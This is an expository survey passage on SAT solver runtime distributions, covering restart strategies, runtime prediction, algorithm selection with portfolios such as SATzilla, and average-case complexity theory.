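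Whether restarts help depends on the shape of the distribution. For an exponential distribution with mean m, the expected time spent on each run is m times the probability that the run finishes before the cutoff, so the expected total time is m at every cutoff. Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, shows that restarts help if the median is less than half the mean, because a run cut off at the median finishes half the time, which makes the expected total at most twice the median. He also shows that doubling every running time doesn't change whether restarts help. For a log-normal distribution, where the logarithm of the running time is normal, some cutoff always helps, but the gain is marginal unless the standard deviation of the natural logarithm exceeds about 0.8.

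A fixed cutoff can prevent a solver from ever refuting an unsatisfiable formula. Suppose a DPLL solver, which learns no clauses, needs at least 10,000 backtracks to refute a formula under any seed. If it restarts every 5,000 backtracks, the probability that a run finishes before the cutoff, P(X ≤ c), is zero.

The calculation also assumes that every run uses fresh, independent random choices. *Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (2026) gives an exact condition for restarts to produce exponentially thin tails when the random choices can be correlated. It also shows that in some cases no restart rule, even one that uses the whole history, can guarantee that the algorithm finishes.

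Users with several processors can instead run copies of the solver side by side. If M independent copies start together, the chance that none has finished by time t is P(X > t)ᴹ. For the x^(−½) distribution this is t^(−M/2), so the mean time until the first copy finishes is still infinite with two copies, but with four it is 2, for a total of 8 units of processor time. *Constraint Satisfaction Programming for the No-three-in-line Problem* (2026) applies the same formula to a puzzle about placing points on a 34-by-34 grid, using runtimes from 10,436 runs of the solver CP-SAT. With many copies, the time until the first one finishes depends mainly on the shortest runtimes in the distribution.

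Restarts also help outside logic. Amato, Ashur and Har-Peled applied them to randomised programs that plan a robot's path, some of which occasionally take extremely long on simple problems (*Faster Sampling-Based Motion Planning via Restarts*, 2025). In many cases, restarts made the programs at least three times faster.

### Restarting without knowing the distribution

Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman proved in 1993 that if the runtime distribution is known, no strategy has a lower expected time than restarting at the best fixed cutoff. But users rarely know the distribution for a new instance. For them, Luby and colleagues devised a universal sequence of run lengths:

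1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Whenever two runs of the same length have finished, the next run is twice as long. For every runtime distribution, this strategy's expected total time is at most a logarithmic factor larger than that of the best fixed cutoff. No other strategy designed without knowledge of the distribution can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

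The logarithm comes from how the sequence divides its time among run lengths. By the end of the first run of length 4, there have been four runs of length 1, two of length 2 and one of length 4, so each length has received 4 units of time. In general, by the end of the first run of length 2ᵏ, each of the k + 1 lengths has received 2ᵏ units. If one of these lengths is close to the best cutoff, it has received 1/(k + 1) of the total time, and k grows only logarithmically with that total.

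For the x^(−½) distribution, the sequence has an expected total time of about 10.6, compared with 5.8 for the best cutoff. This increase is modest, given that the sequence can be used without knowing the distribution. Its run lengths also grow without limit, so it eventually allows a run long enough to refute an unsatisfiable formula.

Its practical record is more mixed. Gomes and colleagues found that it often reached useful run lengths too slowly. They preferred to find a good cutoff by trial and error, since good cutoffs tend to be similar within a family of problems. Lorenz argues that a cutoff based on an already measured runtime distribution for a class of problems can avoid the logarithmic factor.

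### Long tails in local search

Later work found a milder kind of tail in local search. The distribution of a runtime X is long-tailed if, for any fixed extra time y, the ratio P(X > x + y) / P(X > x) approaches 1 as x grows. This means that the chance of a run finishing in the next minute approaches zero as the run gets longer. Every power law has this property, but so does the log-normal distribution, whose mean and variance are always finite.

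Wörz and Lorenz (2021) took satisfiable formulas and made 5,000 versions of each by adding random clauses that follow from the original by resolution, which leaves the solutions unchanged. They solved each version with 100 seeds and recorded the average number of flips. For the simplest of their three solvers, Schöning's random walk, a statistical test rejected a log-normal distribution of these averages for only 5 of 230 formulas, no more than expected by chance. For probSAT, the test rejected it for 7 of 55, mostly small formulas.

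This doesn't contradict the earlier result for Walksat, because Gomes and colleagues measured the spread over seeds on one formula, while Wörz and Lorenz averaged over seeds and measured the spread over equivalent ways of writing it. Their result suggests that the way a formula is written can make local search unusually slow, even when the solutions stay the same. A longer study, *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (Lorenz and Wörz, 2022), found that a related family, the Johnson SB distributions, fitted even better and approached the log-normal. Lorenz and Wörz also proved that the runtimes of Schöning's algorithm approximately follow this family.

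Wörz and Lorenz also proved that, under mild technical conditions, restarts lower the expected runtime of any long-tailed algorithm. But the gain can be small. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) reports an average speedup of only 1.393 times, far below the hundredfold gains possible with heavy tails.

### Do heavy tails explain restarts in clause-learning solvers?

Heavy tails probably don't fully explain why frequent restarts help CDCL solvers, though they are the traditional explanation. The formula for runtime with restarts assumes that each run starts afresh, but a CDCL solver keeps its learned clauses when it restarts. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *A Reinforcement Learning based Reset Policy for CDCL SAT Solvers*, point out that most solvers also keep their activity scores, which determine the next variable to branch on. After a restart, the solver therefore tends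 to return to nearly the same part of the search space.

Liu and colleagues compared ordinary restarts with resets, which also randomise the activity scores. If restarts helped mainly by escaping bad early choices, resets should generally work better. On formulas derived from bitcoin mining, performance did improve as resets became more frequent, but on formulas from the main track of the SAT Competition, frequent resets made the solvers slower. There, the information that a restart preserves seems to help more than a fresh start. A version that learned during the run when to reset beat the original solvers on both sets of formulas.

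Another explanation for why restarts help concerns the refutations that solvers build. *Learning-Sensitive Backdoors with Restarts* extends the idea of a backdoor to solvers that learn clauses while they search. It proves that allowing restarts can make the smallest backdoor exponentially smaller if the solver can't jump back over several decisions at once. Restarts help in this case because the solver can learn useful clauses in a different order. This argument doesn't depend on a heavy-tailed runtime distribution.

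The running times of clause-learning solvers still vary widely. In *Too much information*, Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz (2022) took 53 formulas from the 2020 SAT Competition and recorded every clause that the solver Glucose learned while solving each one. They then made 5,000 extended versions of each formula, each with a random 1% of its recorded clauses added, and solved them all. The original formulas took at most 95 minutes, but some extended versions took more than ten days, even though the added clauses came from a successful run on the same formula and typically made it only about 3% larger.

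Adding the clauses significantly raised the mean running time for 12 of 19 satisfiable formulas and 9 of 34 unsatisfiable ones, so the steadier times of tree search on unsolvable instances may not carry over to modern solvers. The distributions often had several peaks, and mixtures of Weibull distributions fitted them well. Some of the distributions were long-tailed, but Krüger and colleagues stress that this isn't the same as a power law. They conclude that deleting learned clauses helps solvers by removing some that misdirect the search, as well as by shrinking the formula, which speeds up unit propagation.

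Solver designers mostly choose restart rules by experiment. In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025), language models rewrote parts of a solver's code. One rule they produced replaces fixed restart thresholds with ones that depend on the quality of the learned clauses and the rate of conflicts.

### Predicting the whole distribution

A model that predicts the whole runtime distribution would let a user estimate the chance of a timeout, or choose a restart cutoff, before the first run. Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter built such a model, DistNet, in *Neural Networks for Predicting Algorithm Runtime Distributions* (2017). They choose a family of distributions, such as the two-parameter log-normal, and train a small neural network to predict the parameters from an instance's features. Training makes the observed running times as probable as possible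 under the predicted distributions.

They tested it on seven data sets from five SAT and planning programs, with 100 runs per instance. The log-normal fit best or tied for best on all seven. Even on the worst data set, a statistical test rejected it for only about 15% of the instances. DistNet's predictions for new instances were at least as good as those of random forests on every data set, and clearly better on some. It also needed fewer runs. On one data set, it predicted better with 16 runs per instance than a random forest did with 100, which would save almost 2,000 hours of processor time.

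These results provide little evidence about heavy tails, because Eggensperger and colleagues kept only instances that the solver finished within the time limit on every run. If each run on an instance has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the limit, the instance has a 39% chance of being excluded after 100 runs. A later version of this model, *Bayes DistNet*, also learns from unfinished runs.

### Predicting from the start of a run

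The first steps of a run may show whether it has made a bad early choice. In *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems*, Horvitz, Ruan and colleagues (2001) used a solver's behavior over its first 1,000 choices to predict whether a run would be longer or shorter than the median. The solver was completing Latin squares of order 34 with 380 empty cells. They trained a decision tree on 4,000 runs on one square and tested it on 1,000 more.

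In the best case, the model was right 96.3% of the time, where guessing would be right about half the time. On ten other squares, each with its own model, the average was 81.2%. A model for single runs on many different squares was right 71.5% of the time. For the general SAT solver Satz, accuracy was 60.3% on a single square and 71.5% across many. The specialised solver's models could use features specific to Latin squares, such as how evenly the empty cells were spread over rows and columns, which probably explains much of their advantage.

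Predictions tended to improve as a run went on. On one square where the median run took nearly 18,000 choices, a model for all runs was right 79.3% of the time, compared with 85.0% for a model for runs that had already passed 11,000 choices.

A solver can use such a prediction to decide when to restart. It runs for a fixed number of steps, then restarts if the model predicts a long run and otherwise continues up to a cutoff. Suppose the model makes its prediction at 1,000 steps, before any run has finished, and half of runs finish by a cutoff of 10,000. Suppose also that the model is right 80% of the time for both long and short runs. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the solver needs 2.5 attempts on average. Half of the attempts continue past 1,000 steps. If each of those counts as the full 10,000, the average attempt takes 5,500 steps, for a total of 13,750. Restarting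 every 10,000 steps without a model takes 20,000 by the same count. In this example, the model reduces the total only if it is right more than 55% of the time.

For the square with the most accurate model, Horvitz and colleagues calculated an expected time of 27,000 steps with such a policy, compared with 38,000 for the best fixed cutoff. This is consistent with Luby and colleagues' result that a fixed cutoff is optimal, because that result assumes the only information available about a run is whether it has finished.

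Haim and Walsh (2009), in *Online Estimation of SAT Solving Runtime*, estimated how long a clause-learning solver would take, using data collected between 2,000 and 50,000 backtracks into the search. Runtime was again harder to predict for satisfiable formulas, whether they were random or came from program and circuit checking. For the checking formulas, the estimates improved when the solver used restarts. Haim and Walsh suggest that restarts before the observation period reduced the noise in their measurements.

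## Algorithm portfolios and SATzilla

A user with several solvers can often avoid a long run by switching to another solver. To choose among them, a model only has to predict which will finish first, and it can do this correctly even when its predicted times are far off.

John Rice posed the general problem in 1976. Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues formalize it in *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018). Given a set I of instances, a set A of algorithms, and a measure m(a, i) of how well algorithm a performs on instance i, the task is to find a selector S that assigns an algorithm S(i) to every instance i so that overall performance is as good as possible. If m is running time, that means minimizing the sum of m(S(i), i) over all instances. In practice, a selector works from features of the instance, so two instances with the same features get the same algorithm. According to *Algorithm Selection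 with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings* (2026), Rice thought that finding good features was among the "most important, yet nebulous" parts of the problem.

### One solver, several at once, or several in turn

The most common way to choose a solver is to test every solver on a representative set of instances and always use the one with the best average performance. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *SATzilla*, call this "winner-take-all" and point out that it leads people to neglect solvers that are poor on average but very good on particular instances.

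Bernardo Huberman, Rajan Lukose and Tad Hogg introduced the term "algorithm portfolio" in 1997 for running several algorithms in parallel, possibly with unequal shares of processor time. A schedule instead runs solvers one after another, each up to a time limit. Kerschke and colleagues would reserve "portfolio" for parallel runs, but Xu and colleagues also use it for schedules and for selecting a single solver.

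Suppose three solvers would need 2, 400 and 3,000 seconds for a formula, and the user has one processor. Choosing one solver and running only that one takes 2 seconds if the choice is right and 400 or 3,000 if it is wrong, plus the time to compute features. Running all three at once with equal shares of the processor takes 6 seconds. Running them one after another, for up to 100 seconds each, takes 2 seconds if the fastest goes first and 202 if it goes last.

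Sharing time among the solvers looks best here, but it does badly on formulas that are slow for all of them. If each of the three solvers needs 2,000 seconds, equal shares take 6,000, which is over the SAT Competition's limit of 5,000. A selector would finish in time whichever solver it chose. Sharing also takes longer as the number of solvers grows, and some portfolios have 30 or more.

### Scoring a selector

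Researchers compare a selector with two reference points. The single best solver is the one with the best average performance over all instances. The virtual best solver is a hypothetical program that always runs the fastest solver for each instance and spends no time choosing it. Nobody can run it on a new instance, because that would require knowing in advance how long every solver takes on it.

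Averages also need a rule for timeouts. The penalised average runtime (PAR) counts each unsolved instance as a multiple of the time limit, ten times for PAR10 and twice for PAR2. In this invented example, the limit is 1,000 seconds.

| Instance | Solver A | Solver B | Solver C | Virtual best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 s | 200 s | timeout | 10 s |
| 2 | 600 s | 20 s | timeout | 20 s |
| 3 | timeout | timeout | 40 s | 40 s |
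| 4 | 50 s | timeout | 900 s | 50 s |
| PAR10 | 2,665 | 5,055 | 5,235 | 30 |

A is the single best solver, and the gap between it and the virtual best solver is 2,665 − 30 = 2,635. The usual score for a selector is the share of this gap that it closes:

share closed = (PAR10 of single best − PAR10 of selector) / (PAR10 of single best − PAR10 of virtual best)

One selector picks the fastest solver for every instance except instance 2, where it picks A. Without feature computation time, its PAR10 is (10 + 600 + 40 + 50)/4 = 175, so it closes 94% of the gap. A second selector errs only on instance 4, where it picks B and times out. Its PAR10 is 2,517.5, so it closes only 6% of the gap, even though both selectors picked the fastest solver for three of the four instances. With PAR2, the second selector would close 23%, so the result depends heavily on the size of the penalty.

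The share can also be negative. A selector that always picked C would do much worse than one that always picked A. According to Kerschke and colleagues, the best selectors for combinatorial problems have closed between 25% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem.

### Why it helps if solvers fail on different formulas

Solver C has the worst average in the table but contributes the most to the portfolio. Without C, no solver in the portfolio solves instance 3, and the virtual best solver's PAR10 rises from 30 to 2,520. Removing B instead raises the PAR10 only to 175.

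Suppose two solvers each solve half of a set of formulas. If they solve the same half, having both adds nothing. If their successes are independent, at least one of them succeeds on 75% of the formulas, and if they solve opposite halves, together they solve everything. In *SATzilla*, a short 2004 description of an early version, Nudelman, Devkar and colleagues call low correlation "a knife that cuts both ways". With opposite halves, a selector that always chose wrongly would solve nothing, although each solver alone solves half.

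The random formulas in the 2011 SAT Competition are a real example. In *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors*, Xu, Hutter and colleagues count 492 that at least one of nine solvers solved. The local search solver Sparrow solved 362, all satisfiable. MPhaseSAT_M, which can also prove unsatisfiability, solved 255 satisfiable formulas and 104 unsatisfiable ones. Together the two solved at least 466, about 100 more than either alone.

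Some researchers explain these differences with the "no free lunch" theorem, which rules out, under its assumptions, an algorithm that beats all others on every problem. *Using Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Algorithm Selection in Constraint Optimisation* (2026) uses the theorem to motivate algorithm selection. Kerschke and colleagues reject this explanation. They argue that the theorem applies only if completely arbitrary search problems can occur, and that the instances of almost any problem of interest have short descriptions, which excludes most such problems. If they are right, the theorem doesn't prevent a single solver from being the best on every formula people care about, although none has been so far.

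### How SATzilla works

SATzilla is the best-known selector for SAT. The version that Xu and colleagues entered in the 2007 SAT Competition handles a new formula in five steps.

1. Run the pre-solvers. For random and handmade formulas, March_dl04, a tree-search solver, gets 5 seconds, and SAPS, a local search solver, gets 2. If either solves the formula, SATzilla stops.
2. Compute 48 features, with a limit of 60 seconds.
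3. If the features aren't ready by then, run a fixed backup solver and skip the remaining steps.
4. Otherwise, use an empirical hardness model for each solver to predict its running time.
5. Run the solver with the shortest predicted time. If it crashes, run the next one.

Pre-solvers solve a surprising number of formulas within seconds. March_dl04 solved about 48% of both the random and the handmade formulas in its 5 seconds, and SAPS then solved 29% of the remaining random ones. Xu and colleagues chose SAPS partly because its running times had almost no correlation with March_dl04's. Pre-solving avoids computing features for easy formulas and lets the models train only on harder ones, but every formula that the pre-solvers fail on takes 7 seconds longer.

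The backup solver matters mainly for industrial formulas, since feature computation hit its limit on 19% of them and on none of the others. Xu and colleagues picked Eureka as the backup because it did best on such formulas in their validation data. The 2004 version had a more elaborate fallback. If a feature timed out, it switched to a model trained without that feature, on formulas where the same feature had timed out.

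Xu and colleagues started with seven candidate solvers, tried every subset, and kept the subset that did best on validation data. The portfolio for random formulas had only three solvers. Dropping a solver can help even if it is sometimes the fastest, because the model of its runtime may also predict short times for formulas where it is slow.

On a mixture of random, handmade and industrial test formulas, SATzilla took 159 seconds on average, including the time spent on pre-solving and computing features, compared with 389 seconds for the best single solver. The gain was smallest on industrial formulas, where SATzilla was 23% faster than Eureka.

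### Choosing well with poor estimates

Models like Malone and colleagues' can pick the right solver despite large errors in their predicted times, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a selector compares two solvers, and the errors in their predicted base-10 log times are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.7, so that a predicted time is typically off by a factor of 5.

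| Slower solver's time ÷ faster solver's time | Chance of picking the slower one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 38% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 100 | 2% |

Most mistakes add little runtime. Errors that both models share also cancel out. If a formula is harder than its features suggest, both predictions will probably be too short, and their order may still be right. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the chance of a mistake at a ratio of 10 falls from 16% to 2%.

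A selector therefore doesn't need runtime predictions, and SATzilla eventually dropped them. The 2009 version predicted each solver's competition score instead, according to its *SATzilla solver description*. *SATzilla2012* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) replaced the regression models with votes. For every pair of solvers (465 pairs for 31 solvers), a forest of 99 decision trees predicts which of the two will do better on a formula. Each forest casts one vote, and SATzilla runs the solver with the most votes.

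The training is cost-sensitive, meaning each formula's weight is the difference in performance between the two solvers. In the invented table for solvers A and B, with a timeout counted as 10,000 seconds, instances 1 and 4 are examples of "A is better" with weights 190 and 9,950. Instance 2 is an example of "B is better" with weight 580, and instance 3 has weight 0 because both solvers time out. Ordinary classification would give instances 1, 2 and 4 equal weight.

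The change helped most on application formulas, which come mainly from industry. In tests on the 2011 competition's data, the voting version solved 75.3% of them. A version with the older regression method solved 70.3%, fewer than the best single solver, Glucose2, which solved 71.7%. On random formulas the two methods were almost equal, at 80.8% and 80.3%. SATzilla's successes from 2011 on are good evidence that features that are quick to compute can be used to rank solvers, but they don't show how accurately a model can predict running times.

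### SATzilla in competition

SATzilla first competed in 2003, when it took second place in two categories and third in another. It won three gold medals and two others in both 2007 and 2009. Xu and colleagues kept it out of the main competition in 2011 to avoid discouraging work on new solvers. Two other portfolios won 7 gold and 16 other medals in 18 categories that year: 3S, which combines selection with a schedule, and ppfolio, a simple parallel portfolio.

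SATzilla competed again in the SAT Challenge 2012, where each track had 600 formulas and solvers had 900 seconds for each one. The table shows how many formulas each solver solved, according to SAT Challenge 2012's *Results* (2012).

| Track | Virtual best | SATzilla | Best single-engine entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 568 | 531 | 475 (glucose) |
| Hard combinatorial | 529 | 476 | 367 (clasp-crafted) |
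| Random | 558 | 321 | 423 (CCASat) |

SATzilla came first in the application and hard combinatorial tracks, and it also won a separate track for portfolios. Measured in formulas solved, it closed 60% of the gap between glucose and the virtual best solver, and 67% of the gap for clasp-crafted. It came second in the random track because the winner, CCASat, was new and not among the 31 solvers SATzilla could choose from. SATzilla still beat the previous year's winner, Sparrow2011, which solved 303 formulas.

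Xu and colleagues also used SATzilla to measure the marginal contribution of each solver from the 2011 competition, which is the drop in the share of formulas the portfolio solves when it is rebuilt without that solver. These contributions were very different from the competition rankings. Sol ranked 11th of 24 on handmade formulas, but the portfolio would have solved 8.1% fewer without it. Glucose2 won the application category, but the portfolio would have solved only 0.4% fewer without it, because many similar solvers could take its place.

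How often a solver was used was a misleading guide to its value too. EagleUP, a pre-solver for random formulas, accounted for 51.3% of the formulas in the tests, but its marginal contribution was only 2.2%, because other local search solvers could handle nearly all of the same ones. Marginal contribution, however, undervalues solvers that are near-copies of each other. Two versions of the solver March contributed 0.0% and 0.2% when removed separately, but 4.0% when removed together. Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues point out that judging each solver by its own results has the opposite fault, because it wrongly rewards near-copies.

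### The selection competitions of 2015 and 2017

Researchers eventually held competitions for algorithm selectors. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff, 2018) describes two of them, both based on ASlib, a library of data sets. Each data set contains instance features and the recorded result of every algorithm on every instance, so organisers can look up how a selector's choices would have turned out without running any solvers.

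Each competition had eight entries. The 2015 winner, zilla, a successor to SATzilla, closed 66% of the gap in PAR10 on average over 13 data sets. The 2017 winner, ASAP.v2, closed 62% over 11 data sets, most of them new. Lindauer and colleagues conclude that the field made little progress between the two competitions, although the later data sets were more varied. Two of the 2017 entries did worse on average than always using the single best solver.

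Luck also affected ASAP.v2's ranking. Lindauer and colleagues reran the system with 1,500 random seeds on the data set where it had done best, and fewer than 1% of the seeds gave a result as good as its original one. With the median result, it would have come third overall.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of formula. On data from the 2011 SAT Competition, the best entry closed 96% of the gap for random formulas and 70% for handmade ones, but only 13% for industrial ones. This may be because the running times of the industrial solvers were highly correlated, as Xu and colleagues found in their analysis of the same competition. Schedules also waste time on industrial formulas, since even the best solver often needs most of the time limit.

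On random formulas from a 2012 data set, the best entry closed just 23% of the gap to the virtual best solver, but that benchmark is suspect here. Most of the best solvers for these formulas rely heavily on random choices, and the data contain only one run of each solver on each formula. The virtual best solver uses the fastest of the 31 runs on each formula, so its times partly reflect luck. If all 31 solvers were copies of one randomised program, the virtual best solver would still look much faster than any of them, even though a selector could gain nothing by choosing among them. Lindauer and colleagues advise against using this data set.

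### Selecting from the formula's graph

Graph neural networks, which had some success at predicting running times, can also select solvers. In *GraSS*, Zhang, Ghose and colleagues (2024) represent a formula as a graph with one node for each clause and two for each variable, one plain and one negated. They add some handmade features to each node, along with the clause's position in the file, because they found that shuffling the clauses can greatly change the running time of the solver Kissat. The network outputs a probability for each of seven solvers. Training minimises the squared difference between the expected running time under these probabilities and the fastest solver's time, so the mistakes that waste the most time count most.

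The GraSS experiments used 78,727 formulas that check whether circuits are equivalent and 2,088 from past SAT competitions. The SATzilla12 in these experiments is the GraSS team's adaptation of the 2012 voting method, without pre-solvers or probing features.

| | Best single solver | SATzilla12 | GraSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits, average time | 382.8 s | 344.3 s | 341.5 s |
| Circuits, time for features | none | 8.6 s | 1.2 s |
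| Competition, average time | 250.9 s | 222.1 s | 220.3 s |
| Competition, time for features | none | 194.2 s | 33.9 s |

GraSS had the lowest average time on both sets, by about 1%. On the competition formulas it picked the fastest solver only 26% of the time, compared with 37% for SATzilla12 and 45% for a method based on similar past formulas. It still had the lowest average because its wrong picks added less time than those of the other methods.

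However, the average times leave out the time spent computing features. With that time included, GraSS takes about 343 seconds on the circuits and keeps most of its advantage over the best single solver. On the competition formulas, GraSS takes about 254 seconds, slightly longer than the best single solver, and SATzilla12 takes 416. Zhang and colleagues note that the feature times depend on how the formulas are stored, so a faster file format might make GraSS faster than the best single solver there too. As it stands, the experiment doesn't show that selection saves time on competition formulas.

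### Portfolios after 2012

SAT competitions have mostly kept portfolios out of their main tracks since SATzilla's wins in 2012. The SAT Competition (2013) allowed at most two solving engines in its core tracks and sent larger portfolios to an open track. The 2018 competition had a "No-Limits" track for portfolios of any kind. The organisers of SAT Race 2019 barred portfolios altogether, both to exclude entries that merely call other people's solvers and to encourage new solvers written from scratch, since most were variants of MiniSat.

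The SAT Competition's current rules, *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, still bar "pure portfolios" of solvers by different groups. Entrants may combine different methods, such as clause learning and local search, or solvers they wrote entirely themselves. Because of these limits, which don't apply in the Cloud Track, the main competition no longer shows how well a good selector would do against the winner.

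Recent work has tried to replace handmade features, the most laborious part of building a selector. *Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings* introduces ZeroFolio, which reads the instance file as plain text, using no knowledge of what it means. A pretrained model turns the text into a list of numbers, and ZeroFolio picks a solver that did well on the training instances with the most similar lists. Without any tuning, it came within 6–9% of AutoFolio, a selector that tunes its own design for each data set, on the three data sets where published results allowed a comparison. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) instead trains a classifier on a language model's internal representations to predict the best algorithm. In *Synthesizing Feature Extractors* (2026), an AI agent writes the programs that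 compute the features.

Language models can also make the choice or supply the options. *Nominate-then-Adjudicate* (2026) uses a performance model with 20 features that take little computation to shortlist settings for an integer-programming solver, and a language model then picks one. If the language model's answer is invalid, the system uses the setting the performance model ranked highest. *DaSAThco* (2025) has language models write new search rules for a SAT solver, tests combinations of them, and learns which combination suits which type of formula.

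Selectors are also spreading to ordinary software. *Probe-Based Routing for Join Optimizer Selection* (2026) describes a selector that chooses among programs for deciding the order in which a database combines its tables. As in SAT, a single slow choice can take up much of the total time even if most choices are right. So the selector trains on total query time and falls back on the PostgreSQL database's default rule, much as SATzilla falls back on its backup solver.

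## What complexity theory says about predicting hardness cheaply

One can predict whether a solver will finish a formula within t seconds by running it for t seconds. This trivial predictor is always right for a deterministic solver, and it also supplies the answer if the solver finishes. But it takes as long as the run it predicts, so any other predictor is useful only if it takes much less than t seconds. SATzilla's pre-solvers are trivial predictors with a t of a few seconds. An empirical hardness model is meant to predict an hour-long run from a minute or two of measurement. Complexity theory can't determine how well this works on a given collection of formulas, but it shows which general methods are impossible and what a proof of unpredictability would have to assume.

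### No shortcut works for all programs

Suppose a program P can correctly determine, in only t/2 steps, whether any program M halts on any input x within t steps, for any large number t. Then one can write a program D that takes the code of a program M and runs P to determine whether M, given its own code as input, halts within t steps. D then loops forever if P outputs "yes" and halts at once if P outputs "no".

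When D runs on its own code, it does the opposite of what P predicts. If P predicts that D will halt within t steps, D loops forever. If P predicts that it won't, D halts after about t/2 steps. P is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist. The same argument works if P needs 0.9t steps, so for programs in general the trivial predictor is close to the best possible.

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, states that machines with more time can solve yes-or-no problems that no machine can solve with substantially less. Unlike most of the results below, it needs no unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

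The theorem still leaves room for hardness models. P had to handle every program, including one built around P, whereas a hardness model handles one solver, which was written without reference to the model. For some programs, exact prediction is easy. For example, the schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications, whatever the numbers are. A hardness model is also allowed to make mistakes, and the proof shows that P fails on one peculiar input, which may never turn up in practice.

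Encoding D's run as a formula doesn't transfer the contradiction to SAT. The formula needs variables for every step of the run, so reading it takes about as long as the run itself. The formula is also easy to solve, because D's input is fixed and unit propagation can work through the steps in order without guessing.

### What "fast on average" should mean

If a predictor only has to work on the instances that occur in practice, the theory has to include a distribution over instances. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) surveys the branch of complexity theory that does this, which pairs a problem with a distribution over instances for each size n. A distribution is samplable if a polynomial-time program can generate instances from it, and samplable distributions are a reasonable model of any that occur in practice.

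Mean and median running time are both flawed ways to define "efficient on average". The mean can be too sensitive to rare slow inputs. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every input of n bits except one, where it takes 2ⁿ. Its mean is about n² + 1, which is polynomial. A second algorithm that takes the square of this time on each input has an exponential mean of about n⁴ + 2ⁿ, although it is still fast on all inputs but one. The median has the opposite fault, since an algorithm that takes exponential time on 30% of inputs can still have a low median.

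Leonid Levin's definition avoids both problems by requiring longer runs to be correspondingly rarer. An algorithm runs in average polynomial time if, for some polynomial p and some ε > 0,

P(running time ≥ t) ≤ p(n) / t^ε

for every n and t. The probability here is over instances. This allows a power-law tail with any exponent, even one that makes the mean infinite, so heavy tails across a collection of formulas don't stop a solver from being efficient in Levin's sense.

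### Errorless heuristics and predictors

An errorless heuristic is an algorithm that either gives the correct answer or outputs "don't know". Bogdanov and Trevisan call it a scheme if the user can set the maximum share δ of instances on which it outputs "don't know", and it runs in time polynomial in n/δ, where n is the input length. They show that a problem has such a scheme exactly when it has an algorithm that runs in average polynomial time.

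The proof in one direction uses the trivial predictor, which runs the algorithm for up to (p(n)/δ)^(1/ε) steps and outputs "don't know" if it hasn't finished. By Levin's condition, this happens on at most a fraction δ of the instances. With p(n) = n², ε = ½, n = 100 and δ = 1%, the predictor needs up to 10¹² steps, and halving δ quadruples that limit. In the other direction, an algorithm runs the scheme with δ = ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on until it gets an answer.

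A correct solver with a timeout is already an errorless heuristic. A predictor that flags hard instances doesn't answer them, and it can be wrong about which ones are hard. When it runs before a correct solver, its mistakes can waste time or make the user skip instances the solver would have settled, but they never produce a wrong answer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 formulas would reach a one-hour timeout, and the predictor flags 80 of those along with 45 of the other 900. A user who skips every flagged formula saves 80 hours of timeouts, minus the time spent on predictions, and ends up with 145 unsettled formulas instead of 100.

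This is no longer true if the user takes the prediction as the answer. For example, guessing whether a random 3-SAT formula is satisfiable from its ratio of clauses to variables is often right, but it doesn't show which formulas it gets wrong. Bogdanov and Trevisan call such algorithms simply heuristics. Replacing each "don't know" with a guess turns an errorless heuristic into one of these. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, called it worth exploring whether the reverse holds for NP as a whole, so that having heuristics that are usually right would imply having errorless ones. The question was open at the time.

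The theory has to restrict itself to samplable distributions, or something like them, because Levin, and Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, showed that under one distribution good average performance implies good worst-case performance. This distribution gives each string x a probability of about 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is its Kolmogorov complexity with no time limit. If a polynomial-time algorithm errs on some input of length n, then "the first input of length n on which this algorithm errs" is a very short description of one such input, so that input has a probability well above 1/n³. An algorithm that errs with probability at most 1/n³ under this distribution can therefore make only finitely many mistakes. Nobody has an efficient way to sample from the distribution, though, so it may have little to do with instances that people meet.

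### Five possible worlds

P ≠ NP would mean that every efficient SAT algorithm fails on some formulas, but it wouldn't guarantee that anyone can find them. Impagliazzo separates these claims by describing five worlds, each consistent with what mathematicians had proved. He illustrates them with a Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss in front of the class by setting problems that Gauss can't solve but whose answers Grouse can show the class afterwards.

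| World | Do hard NP instances exist? | Can Grouse produce them efficiently? | Does he know the answers? | Is public-key cryptography possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | No | – | – | No |
| Heuristica | Yes | No | – | No |
| Pessiland | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Minicrypt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cryptomania | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In Heuristica, finding a hard instance is itself intractable. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day, and a year to find one that takes him more than a month. The drawback compared with P = NP, Impagliazzo points out, is that the time to solve a problem can depend on how long someone took to think it up. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as posing it, and each new problem builds on the previous solution, so that posing it takes all the time spent so far. Then each round triples the total time, and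 after ten rounds the total is 59,049 times what the first problem took to pose.

His other example is circuit design. An algorithm in Heuristica could check whether most circuits match their specifications, but engineers want to check the smallest possible circuits. Finding those seems to take exponential time, so they could be the rare cases on which the algorithm fails. Success on average cases therefore gives little assurance about the products of a very long search.

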